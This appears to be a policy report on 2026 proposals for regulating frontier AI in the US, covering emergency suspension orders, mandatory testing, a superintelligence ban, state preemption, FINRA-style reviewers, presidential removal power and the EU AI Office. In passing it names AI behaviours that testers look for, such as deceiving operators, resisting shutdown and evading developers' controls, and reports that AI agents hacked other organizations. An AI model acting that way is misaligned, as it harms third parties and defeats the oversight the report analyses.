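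The company then has until March 14 to request a hearing, at which the secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. If the company waits until the last day, the secretary must decide by April 13. The provisional order lapses on April 18, after 45 days, unless the secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order needs written findings and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making new findings.

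The company can challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C., but it can challenge a provisional order only by claiming that the law itself is unconstitutional. It could therefore lose more than a month of sales before a judge considered whether the government had the facts right. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

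The power may also be broader than its name suggests. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, this covers a present chance of a disaster that may be far off. A court might require something more urgent, since Congress presumably meant the word "imminent" to add something.

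This would still be a much fairer process than Anthropic got in June, when the government used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without giving detailed reasons or a deadline. An order under the bill would have to describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them. The bill would also make this process the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The government could try to avoid this rule by giving another reason, such as ordinary export policy, but the company could then sue, arguing that the real reason was catastrophic risk.

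Under that clause, if the commerce secretary failed to see a danger or didn't want to upset the industry, no other agency could step in on that ground. The director of the National Security Agency, who now decides which models count as dangerously good at hacking, could only try to persuade the secretary. In practice the president could also pressure or replace the secretary, so the clause limits other agencies more than it limits the White House.

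Anthropic's own draft is very similar, but a judge would decide whether to suspend a model. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), relaying a report by Politico, describes the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess developers periodically and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Other federal agencies would not be able to suspend it.

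Anthropic's draft fits the fair statutory process it called for in June, but the company also has an obvious interest in the details. Under the draft, officials would have had to convince a judge before Fable 5 went offline, and the Amazon researchers' report might not have been enough. This could be quick, because federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. But a judge would have to weigh technical evidence that only a few specialists understand.

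Tech Times UK reported that critics called Anthropic's draft autocratic and said it would let technology companies dictate acceptable body counts. This seems unfair, since any power to stop a model needs some threshold, and the bipartisan FRONTIER Act has the same numbers. A better criticism is that the draft covers too few dangers. It reportedly applies only to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls, while the FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

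The Senate draft might give the government more power than either. It is hard to assess because the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, and none seems to have appeared since. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report whose sources were two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. According to that report, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not agreed on how much power the government would have.

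Their draft would also create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company that published an honest report on a carelessly designed model might comply with a reporting law but still breach this duty. The duty's effect would depend largely on who could sue over a breach and whether a court could act before anyone got hurt. The press reports don't cover either point.

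The negotiators are John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cruz has said the talks are about catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. According to Stan, the main dispute is over who would run the safety tests. This matters because a government that can block a model but has to rely on the company's own tests will seldom have the evidence to block it.

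### Compulsory testing without a pass mark

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would put the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced AI models. It would forbid anyone to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless the developer takes part in the department's testing program. The threshold is meant to cover only frontier models, not routine commercial AI, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

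The energy secretary could demand a model's weights, code, and training data, along with detailed information about the training. The developer's duty to cooperate would begin when it took steps to start training. The fine for violations would be at least $1 million a day and, unlike the fines in the FRONTIER Act, would have no maximum.

Government testers would attack each model as skillfully as a sophisticated criminal would and estimate how likely it was to cause an "adverse AI incident". That term covers some behavior that a laboratory can test, such as deceiving operators or resisting shutdown, but it also covers a "significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", which nobody can measure by running a model in a secure room. The definition of a loss of control includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, so taken literally it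 would cover an ordinary software bug.

The developer would get a formal report on the risks, but the bill sets no score that a model has to reach. A developer that had cooperated fully could release a model the day after it did badly in every test. On this reading, the bill would make NIST's current kind of testing compulsory and move it to another department, but leave the decision to release a model with its developer.

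The bill could also be read another way, because it doesn't define participation or set a deadline for the tests. If the department decided that a developer was not participating until the tests were complete, the developer would have to wait for them before releasing a model. A shortage of staff could then delay a safe model for months. The bill provides no special appeal, though a developer could probably sue under the general law on federal agencies.

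Hawley and Blumenthal say they want to give Congress evidence from real tests before it decides how to regulate AI. Within 360 days of the bill's passage, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including standards and licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the bill mentions "potential nationalization" as one of them. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

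*Review* (2025), a post on the blog Chemical Facility Security News, objects that the bill, though it gives the department no formal power to regulate AI, would create "a de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to grow. The seven-year limit partly answers this objection, as does a clause requiring Congress to approve any change in which systems the bill covers. The post also points out that the bill provides no new money. This is the more serious complaint, because a compulsory program with no deadline and no budget is likely to be slow. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no action on the bill since September 29, 2025, when the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee.

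### Approval and prohibition

Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their plan on September 3, 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sen. Sanders's office. The bill they unveiled on September 23 would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

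Sanders's reason is that a machine smarter than human beings "could act independently of human control". Some people who build these systems agree, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself. Scholz told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

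Sanders and Casar set out the main steps in their summary. If a company is halfway through training a new frontier model when the bill becomes law, it has to stop at once. It can't apply for anything yet because the department doesn't exist. The president has to nominate a secretary and the Senate has to confirm one, and the department then has to hire experts, write rules and set up a review process. Creating the Department of Homeland Security, which mostly combined existing agencies, took more than a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

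Once the rules are in force, the company resumes training under the supervision of the department, which would monitor frontier systems at every stage. The company then applies to release the finished model. Reviewers must first decide whether the model is a superintelligence. If it is, the company can't release it on any terms, and the department supervises its destruction.

If it isn't, the reviewers look for dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring a command to shut down or carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks. The company has to remove any they find, again under supervision. This may be the hardest step technically, because training a model to refuse harmful requests often doesn't remove the ability, as jailbreaks show. The department might therefore have to either accept strong safeguards instead of removal or refuse almost every capable model.

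Finally, the department approves or rejects the model under its rules. The sponsors' summary leaves the standard for that decision to the department and mentions no deadline or appeal. A company that released the model without permission would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

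The main objection is about the first question, whether a model is a superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. The summary's definition strongly supports this argument, because it covers a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models arguably qualify already if the comparison is with an average person, but not if it is with the leading expert in every field. The summary doesn't specify which comparison applies.

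Hawley and Blumenthal's definition is much narrower. Under their bill, a superintelligence would have to match people at most tasks, work by itself for long periods toward broad goals, and be able to change itself in ways that could defeat human control. Sanders and Casar could answer much of the objection by adopting a similar definition, although a narrower one might apply only when it was too late to act.

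Cappelletti reported that the bill faced long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### State laws

The fiercest argument over the House bills has been about preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act would, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use them. According to a document from Trahan's office, the act would displace California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. It would also "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call noted that the draft makes no distinction between federalizing a law and preempting it.

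Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake". He said it would turn the current floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling, and that states have protected people while Congress has stalled. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said it did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. Trahan's office replied that the federal government could run these protections better, and that state attorneys general would still help enforce them.

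The FRONTIER Act would preempt fewer laws, only those that impose new duties on developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports about catastrophic risks. But the preemption would be permanent rather than limited to three years. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and apply their general laws to developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the same three states' safety laws as the preemption clause's targets. The word "new" might still lead to lawsuits over whether the clause affects laws already in force.

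Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat and a sponsor of both versions, wants uniform standards instead of a patchwork of 50 states' rules, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. That is reasonable for audits and reports, since describing the same model in several formats adds little safety. But the clause protects developers of every size, including those whose models are too small for the bill's own duties, so a state couldn't make them report on catastrophic risks either. It would also stop a state from requiring approval before a release, although the bill creates no federal approval to replace it.

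Anthropic's draft would reportedly preempt some state requirements in the same three areas. The Senate draft would override state AI laws, but it isn't clear which ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has no preemption clause, so states could add their own rules unless those rules conflicted with the federal program.

### NIST's place in each plan

The Great American AI Act would give NIST the most to do. NIST's center would become permanent and could pay technical experts more than ordinary government salaries. It would keep evaluating models and writing voluntary standards, but would also license auditors and revoke their licenses, which is a regulator's job. NIST itself would design a template for documenting AI models, run prize competitions for benchmarks that measure how well AI can do people's jobs, and work with the Energy Department to set up places to test AI.

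The FRONTIER Act moves the licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security and mentions neither NIST nor its center. NIST's work could still matter, because developers would have to explain how their risk plans use widely accepted frameworks, and NIST's is one of the best known. If the commerce secretary had published methods for judging an emergency, the secretary would also have to apply them before issuing a final order. NIST would be the natural agency to write those methods, which would give it much the same role as it had with mattresses.

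The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act also leaves NIST out, and Sanders and Casar don't mention NIST in their summary. Under either bill, NIST's center could keep its voluntary agreements with developers. But a company that had to satisfy testers at another department before a release would have less reason to lend the center its unreleased models and best engineers.

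## Could the reviewer be independent of the companies and of the president?

A reviewer probably can't be fully independent of both the AI companies and the president. If the companies fund and run it, it may go easy on them. If it is a federal agency with power over the companies, the president can probably fire the people in charge. Making a reviewer less dependent on the companies also tends to require government backing, which gives the president more influence over it.

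### How FINRA works

Most plans for an industry-funded reviewer copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organization, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under government supervision. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private nonprofit that licenses securities professionals, monitors the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes. Its budget, which comes mostly from members' fees, is more than $1 billion a year, compared with $10 million for NIST's AI center.

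FINRA's power comes from compulsory membership. Federal law bars nearly all firms from trading securities for the public unless they join, so a firm that FINRA expels has to close or find another business. FINRA can't issue subpoenas, but its rules require members to hand over documents and answer questions, and it can ban people from the industry for refusing.

Suppose an examiner finds that a broker has been buying and selling shares in a retired customer's account just to earn commissions. FINRA's enforcement staff file a complaint, and a panel of one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry usually hears it. The panel can fine, suspend or bar the broker, who can appeal to a FINRA council, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court.

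The SEC also approves or rejects most changes to FINRA's rules after inviting public comment, and can change the rules itself. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board. Member firms elect some of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms.

FINRA has had some bad failures. It and its predecessor regularly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm without discovering the largest known Ponzi scheme. Madoff had once sat on the predecessor's board. But he ran the scheme through an investment advisory business that FINRA had no power to inspect, and the SEC, which could inspect it, missed the scheme too. The case is therefore weak evidence that industry funding makes a regulator lenient.

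### The Hassabis and Treasury plans

On July 14, 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The Frontier AI Standards Body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly, perhaps every three months at first. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as a frontier model, whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt.

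At first, developers would voluntarily give the body access to their frontier models up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Industry would provide most of the funding, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

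Hassabis doesn't specify who would decide that the tests were good enough to become mandatory. That decision matters because it would turn evaluation into approval. The body couldn't make the tests mandatory by itself, since developers could ignore it until Congress passed a law. Hassabis expects this step to follow quickly, but the history of FINRA suggests it might not. Congress allowed brokers to form supervised associations in 1938 but didn't require nearly all firms to join one until 1983.

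Hassabis wanted the body to start work "before year-end" and said talks with the administration were going well, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing that plan in July, but President Trump had not yet seen it, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in Claims Journal.

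The Treasury plan was meant to satisfy AI companies, which were frustrated by unpredictable interventions such as the suspension of Fable 5, and Wall Street firms, which were worried about cyberattacks. Both industries would help set the safety standards. This could be an advantage over a body that only AI developers fund, because banks would suffer from a model that was good at hacking, so they would have a reason to insist on strict tests.

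The report left open what the tests would cover, who would pay for them and what the SEC would do. The SEC would be an odd supervisor for AI, because its staff know about trading and financial disclosure, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded. If the SEC couldn't judge whether a test was any good, it would have to trust the body it was supposed to supervise.

The plan has since stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the effort. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

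By late September 2026, those three companies were planning their own body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would write standards for testing models before release, reporting accidents and certifying auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself or how it would divide the work with NIST's center. As of early December, it does not appear to have launched.

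This version of the plan keeps industry funding but drops government supervision, and nothing suggests that membership would be compulsory. A company that got a bad result could therefore leave. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the body would have. According to 李, Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to join the first round of evaluations.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez has a commercial interest in the matter, but companies have misused private standards before. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private association might approve plastic conduit in its model electrical code, which many states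 and cities adopt as law. They recruited more than 200 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that antitrust law applied to such vote-packing.

A body with better motives could also face antitrust problems, because rival companies that agree to delay their products risk breaking the law even if they do it for safety. Courts have sometimes exempted stock exchanges and brokers from antitrust claims because the SEC closely supervises the conduct in question. A body without a government supervisor couldn't count on the same treatment if it tried to coordinate the slowdown Hassabis has in mind.

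### Who chooses and pays the auditors?

Who pays for safety reviews has become a more urgent question. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Like the verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, these auditors might win business by being lenient.

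In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi (formerly NIST's chief AI advisor) and Duffy (2026) compare this danger to what happened with credit ratings. Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a bond is to be repaid, and the bond's issuer usually pays for the rating. So a bank selling bonds backed by mortgages could choose whichever agency rated them most generously. The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

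The comparison with credit rating agencies fits private auditors better than it fits a body like FINRA. Bond issuers could choose which agency to pay, but a brokerage firm fined by FINRA can't switch to a more lenient competitor. Compulsory fees paid to a single reviewer are therefore much safer than fees paid to an auditor the company chooses.

A FINRA for AI would depend more on each company it oversees than FINRA does. FINRA collects fees from thousands of firms, but only a handful of companies develop frontier AI. If five developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a fifth of the budget. They would also employ most of the people qualified to work at the reviewer, so a tester might be reluctant to antagonize a likely future employer.

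A board with a majority of outsiders offers some protection, but Nguyen and colleagues warn of "composition drift", in which the conflicts of interest of a board's public representatives can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. Suppose a computer science professor joins the board with no ties to the industry. Two years later, a developer is paying for the professor's laboratory and has hired three of the professor's students, but the professor still officially counts as a public member. Rules on conflicts of interest would have to apply throughout each member's term, and probably for some time afterward.

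It might also be hard to find independent experts. Paul Christiano was under consideration as a scientific adviser to the companies' planned body, according to 李, who describes him as both a board member of the OpenAI Foundation and an adviser to NIST's center.

Nguyen and colleagues would separate three functions in structure and funding. The first is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", which should be funded only from outside the industry. The second is infrastructure, the shared equipment and software for testing, which AI companies could fund through an engineering body such as MLCommons. The third is evaluation, the testing of particular models.

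This division is sensible because companies have much less to gain from influencing a shared computer cluster than from influencing the definition of an acceptable risk. NIST already writes specifications with public money, so it could take on the first function without new powers, although it would need a bigger budget. But the separation can't be complete, because whoever controls the equipment can make some tests easy and others impossible, for example by never building a simulated network hard enough to challenge the best models.

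The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) focuses on the third function. It proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system. The clearinghouse would assign an auditor to each audit, so an auditor that found serious problems in a model would not have to worry that the developer would hire someone else next time.

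An experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for this idea. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors tended to report figures just below the legal limit, whatever the true level was. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to try a different system at some of 473 plants. Under this system, the auditors were chosen at random, got a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that someone might repeat their measurements. They became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

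The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. The repeat measurements may have been essential, and they would be harder for AI. An inspector can check a chimney reading with a second probe, but two competent laboratories can test the same AI model in different ways and honestly disagree.

The clearinghouse's more obvious weakness is that participation is voluntary. A developer that expected a bad result could stay out and hire a friendlier auditor. Buyers, insurers or a law would have to give developers a reason to join.

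Congress considered a similar system in 2010, when the Senate voted to have a board choose which credit-rating agency would rate certain bonds. The final law only told the SEC to study the idea and to act if it saw fit, and the SEC never set up the system.

### Secret findings and access to models

A body that tests AI for weapons knowledge will have a problem FINRA has never had. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some of its findings would be national security secrets, and that its access to unreleased models from every leading developer would make it a prime target for spies. If it shared everything with the intelligence agencies, it could become a branch of them without being bound by their legal controls. If it avoided dangerous subjects, the government might first learn what a model could do from an adversary using it.

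The need for security clearances would also give the president influence over a private reviewer. The executive branch decides who gets one, and a tester or board member without one couldn't see classified results. An administration that disliked a board member could deny or withdraw their clearance even if it couldn't dismiss them. The reviewer could limit this influence by keeping its classified work in a small separate unit and publishing everything else.

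The reviewer would also depend on developers for access to their models, which they currently grant as they see fit, one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements. Even with secure funding and an excellent board, it could test only what the companies chose to show it. FINRA solved this problem with compulsory membership, but requiring the same of AI developers would take an act of Congress.

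Nguyen and colleagues also doubt that foreign allies would accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. They expect the American public to distrust a reviewer that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Covering those subjects is a lot to expect of a testing body, because a laboratory can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but the effect of AI on employment is a question for economists and elected officials.

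### The president's power to fire regulators

For most of the past century, Congress tried to protect certain regulators from the president by allowing their leaders to be dismissed only for a good reason. The law usually defined this as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Disagreement about policy did not count. In 1935, the Supreme Court upheld this protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

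The court overruled that decision by six votes to three on June 29, 2026, in a case about Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner whom Trump had dismissed. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the court reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to the president alone. Anyone else who uses it acts on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will.

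The court did not fully define executive power, but it said that an agency uses it when it applies a law to private parties. This includes writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in the government's name. A regulator that could fine an AI developer or block a model would clearly have executive power. The three dissenting justices said the decision upset more than a century of law and practice.

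On the same day, the court upheld removal protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI agency would have no such tradition. Removal protection also has limits where it survives, because a president who needs a reason to dismiss an official can look for one. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage agreements, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* recounts.

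The ruling probably affects the SEC, since its commissioners also write binding rules and bring cases. If so, an AI body modeled on FINRA would have a supervisor that answers to the president. The president couldn't directly dismiss the body's directors, but could replace SEC commissioners who approved rules the White House opposed.

Congress doesn't seem to be trying to make AI regulators independent of the president. According to Hashim and colleagues, the three strongest bills in early December 2026 would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The bills are a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, a draft called the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release. The president could dismiss the commerce secretary at will even before the *Slaughter* decision, so the decision makes little difference to these plans.

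The ruling leaves more room for a body that only tests models and publishes the results, since that may not count as executive power. The court didn't decide that question, and a testing board whose members the president couldn't fire would probably face a lawsuit. Congress would take less legal risk by putting the testers in the legislative branch, alongside the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The president can't fire the head of that office, who serves a 15-year term. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a testing body there could warn the public about a model but couldn't stop its release.

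### Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission

Cass Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, proposes an agency with a much wider range of powers. Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation under President Barack Obama, calls his notes preliminary and tentative. The commission would have five members, including a chair, because a group deliberates more and brings more points of view than a single head.

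It could investigate companies, require regular reports from them, write rules, impose fines, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Courts could review its rules and fines, and probably its emergency orders. It might have to report on the risks of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in classified and unclassified versions. Sunstein is undecided about whether it should license models and whether AI companies should fund it.

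Sunstein thinks that the commission should ideally be independent, to reduce political pressure, but that Congress probably can't make it independent after the recent ruling. The president could instead publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Sunstein concedes that nobody could enforce the promise but thinks it could still be important.

The president's promise would offer some protection if breaking it were politically damaging, for example if the president had made it to win senators' votes for the law. The protection would be weakest in the most important cases, because a president who badly wanted a model released or blocked might accept a few days of bad headlines, and the next president would not have made the promise.

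### Substitutes for removal protection

Congress can still use other means to make an agency harder for a president to control. One is a law that gives the agency a steady income, so that it doesn't have to ask for money every year. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, up to a legal limit, and the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. An AI regulator could be funded in a similar way, or through compulsory fees from developers.

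Fixed funding protects an agency better against Congress than against the president, who can choose a head who doesn't want to spend the money. In February 2025, the bureau's acting director, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would take no money for the next quarter. To prevent this, the law would have to require the agency to collect its fees and spend them on specific tests.

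A duty to publish is harder to evade. A law could require the reviewer to release its findings on every frontier model by a fixed date, leaving out only material that would help an attacker, and let people sue if it didn't. This would address pauses like the one that officials reportedly told NIST's center to make in its publications. A president could still appoint someone who ran easy tests, so the reviewer would have to publish its methods too.

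Voting rules can also help on a commission with several members. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority for the commission to act. If an AI commission had three members from the president's party and two from the other, and needed four votes to make a decision, the president's party would need at least one vote from the other side. The Senate would also gain some influence, because it could refuse to confirm nominees and leave the commission without a quorum.

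These rules prevent action, and whether that makes people safer depends on the law. A deadlock lets the developer release a model if the commission needs four votes to block it, but keeps even a harmless model off the market if the developer needs four votes for permission. Vacancies can also paralyze a commission. The Federal Election Commission needs four votes for most important decisions, but by May 2025 it was down to three members, after Trump removed one and others left. It could no longer open investigations or impose penalties.

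Another advantage of a commission with several members is that those who lose a vote can publish their reasons. A commissioner who thought colleagues had approved a dangerous model to please the White House could say so in detail. But this works only while dissenters remain in office, and in March 2025 Trump dismissed both Slaughter and the FTC's only other Democrat.

### Limits on giving public power to a private body

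The Constitution also limits Congress's ability to give a private body the power to approve AI models, an option that might appeal to Congress because the president can't directly fire the head of a private organization. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for the whole industry, partly because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Four years later, the court upheld a law under which local boards of coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them.

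Courts still look for this kind of supervision. In 2020 Congress let a private authority write national safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing. A federal appeals court struck the law down in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could not change the authority's rules on its own initiative. Congress gave the FTC that power a few weeks later, and other appeals courts then upheld the law. Those courts found that the FTC also had enough control over the authority's enforcement powers, but the first court disagreed.

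FINRA ran into similar trouble when it tried to expel a brokerage firm, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In November 2024, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA couldn't expel the firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time for seeking review had run out. The ruling was preliminary, but the court thought Alpine was likely to win its argument that a private body can't make the final decision on whether a company stays in business.

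Congress can't get around these limits just by calling a government body private. In 2002 it created a board, appointed by the SEC, to oversee the auditors of public companies, and declared the board a nonprofit corporation outside the government. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the board as part of the government and struck down part of its members' protection from removal.

Hassabis's voluntary stage probably avoids these problems, because a developer that disagreed with the reviewer could release its model anyway. The mandatory stage would need a government agency that could change the tests and overrule the results. For ordinary releases, the agency could review the private reviewer's decision within the 30-day testing period. In an emergency, the reviewer could send its evidence to the agency and ask for an immediate order. An official whom the president could dismiss would decide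 whether to issue it.

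## What powers do the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and US states use?

Of these governments, only China makes companies pass an official review before they launch a chatbot for the public, and the review mostly covers political content. The European Union can demand documents, test models, impose large fines and take a model off the market, but developers don't need its permission to release one. Britain's testing institute is strong but has no legal powers. California and New York have legal powers, but neither has a laboratory.

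| Place | Who tests advanced models | Who enforces the rules | Can the rules stop a release? | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers; the AI Office can run its own tests | The AI Office | Not in advance, but the office can restrict or recall a model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute, by agreement | No regulator for frontier models | No | None |
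| China | Companies, then the internet regulator | The internet regulator | Yes, for services offered to the public | Suspension of the service |
| California | Developers | Attorney general | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Developers | Attorney general and a new state office | No | $3 million for a repeat violation |

### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Most providers of these models must document how they built them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them (including by attacking them), reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.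 That is a tenth of the threshold in two of the bills before Congress, so the act covers more models than those bills would.

Providers had to comply from August 2, 2025, but for the first year nobody could punish them if they didn't. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and uses them through its AI Office, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

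Suppose the AI Office suspects that a developer has underestimated how well its model can attack power grids. The office normally starts by discussing the developer's tests and safeguards with it, which the European Commission calls a technical compliance dialogue. If the answers are poor, the office can formally request the test records. A developer that refuses can be fined for the refusal alone, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

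If the records are insufficient, the office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that these evaluations can include access to source code. If the tests raise a serious concern, the office can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw the model. A developer with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

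Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, so officials may hear about a model while it is still in training. Most of the relevant developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to send the AI Office a safety report by about the time of release. But a developer can release a model without official approval, even if the office has not yet accepted the report. Officials may therefore have to build a case after the model is on sale, which may be too late if it is open-weight.

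### How the AI Office has used its powers

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it got the power to do so. Providers of the most advanced models got extra questions about their safety duties. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the office's approach before these requests as very cooperative. Mätzler, who wrote it, is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU and saw the process from their side.

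More than 30 providers received requests, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. Some questions were about the safety of advanced models, and others were about copyright and transparency, especially for companies that had stayed out of the office's voluntary talks. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, confirmed to Euractiv that this was the first use of the new powers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

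In October Virkkunen disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents hacked other organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the EU AI Office found insufficient.

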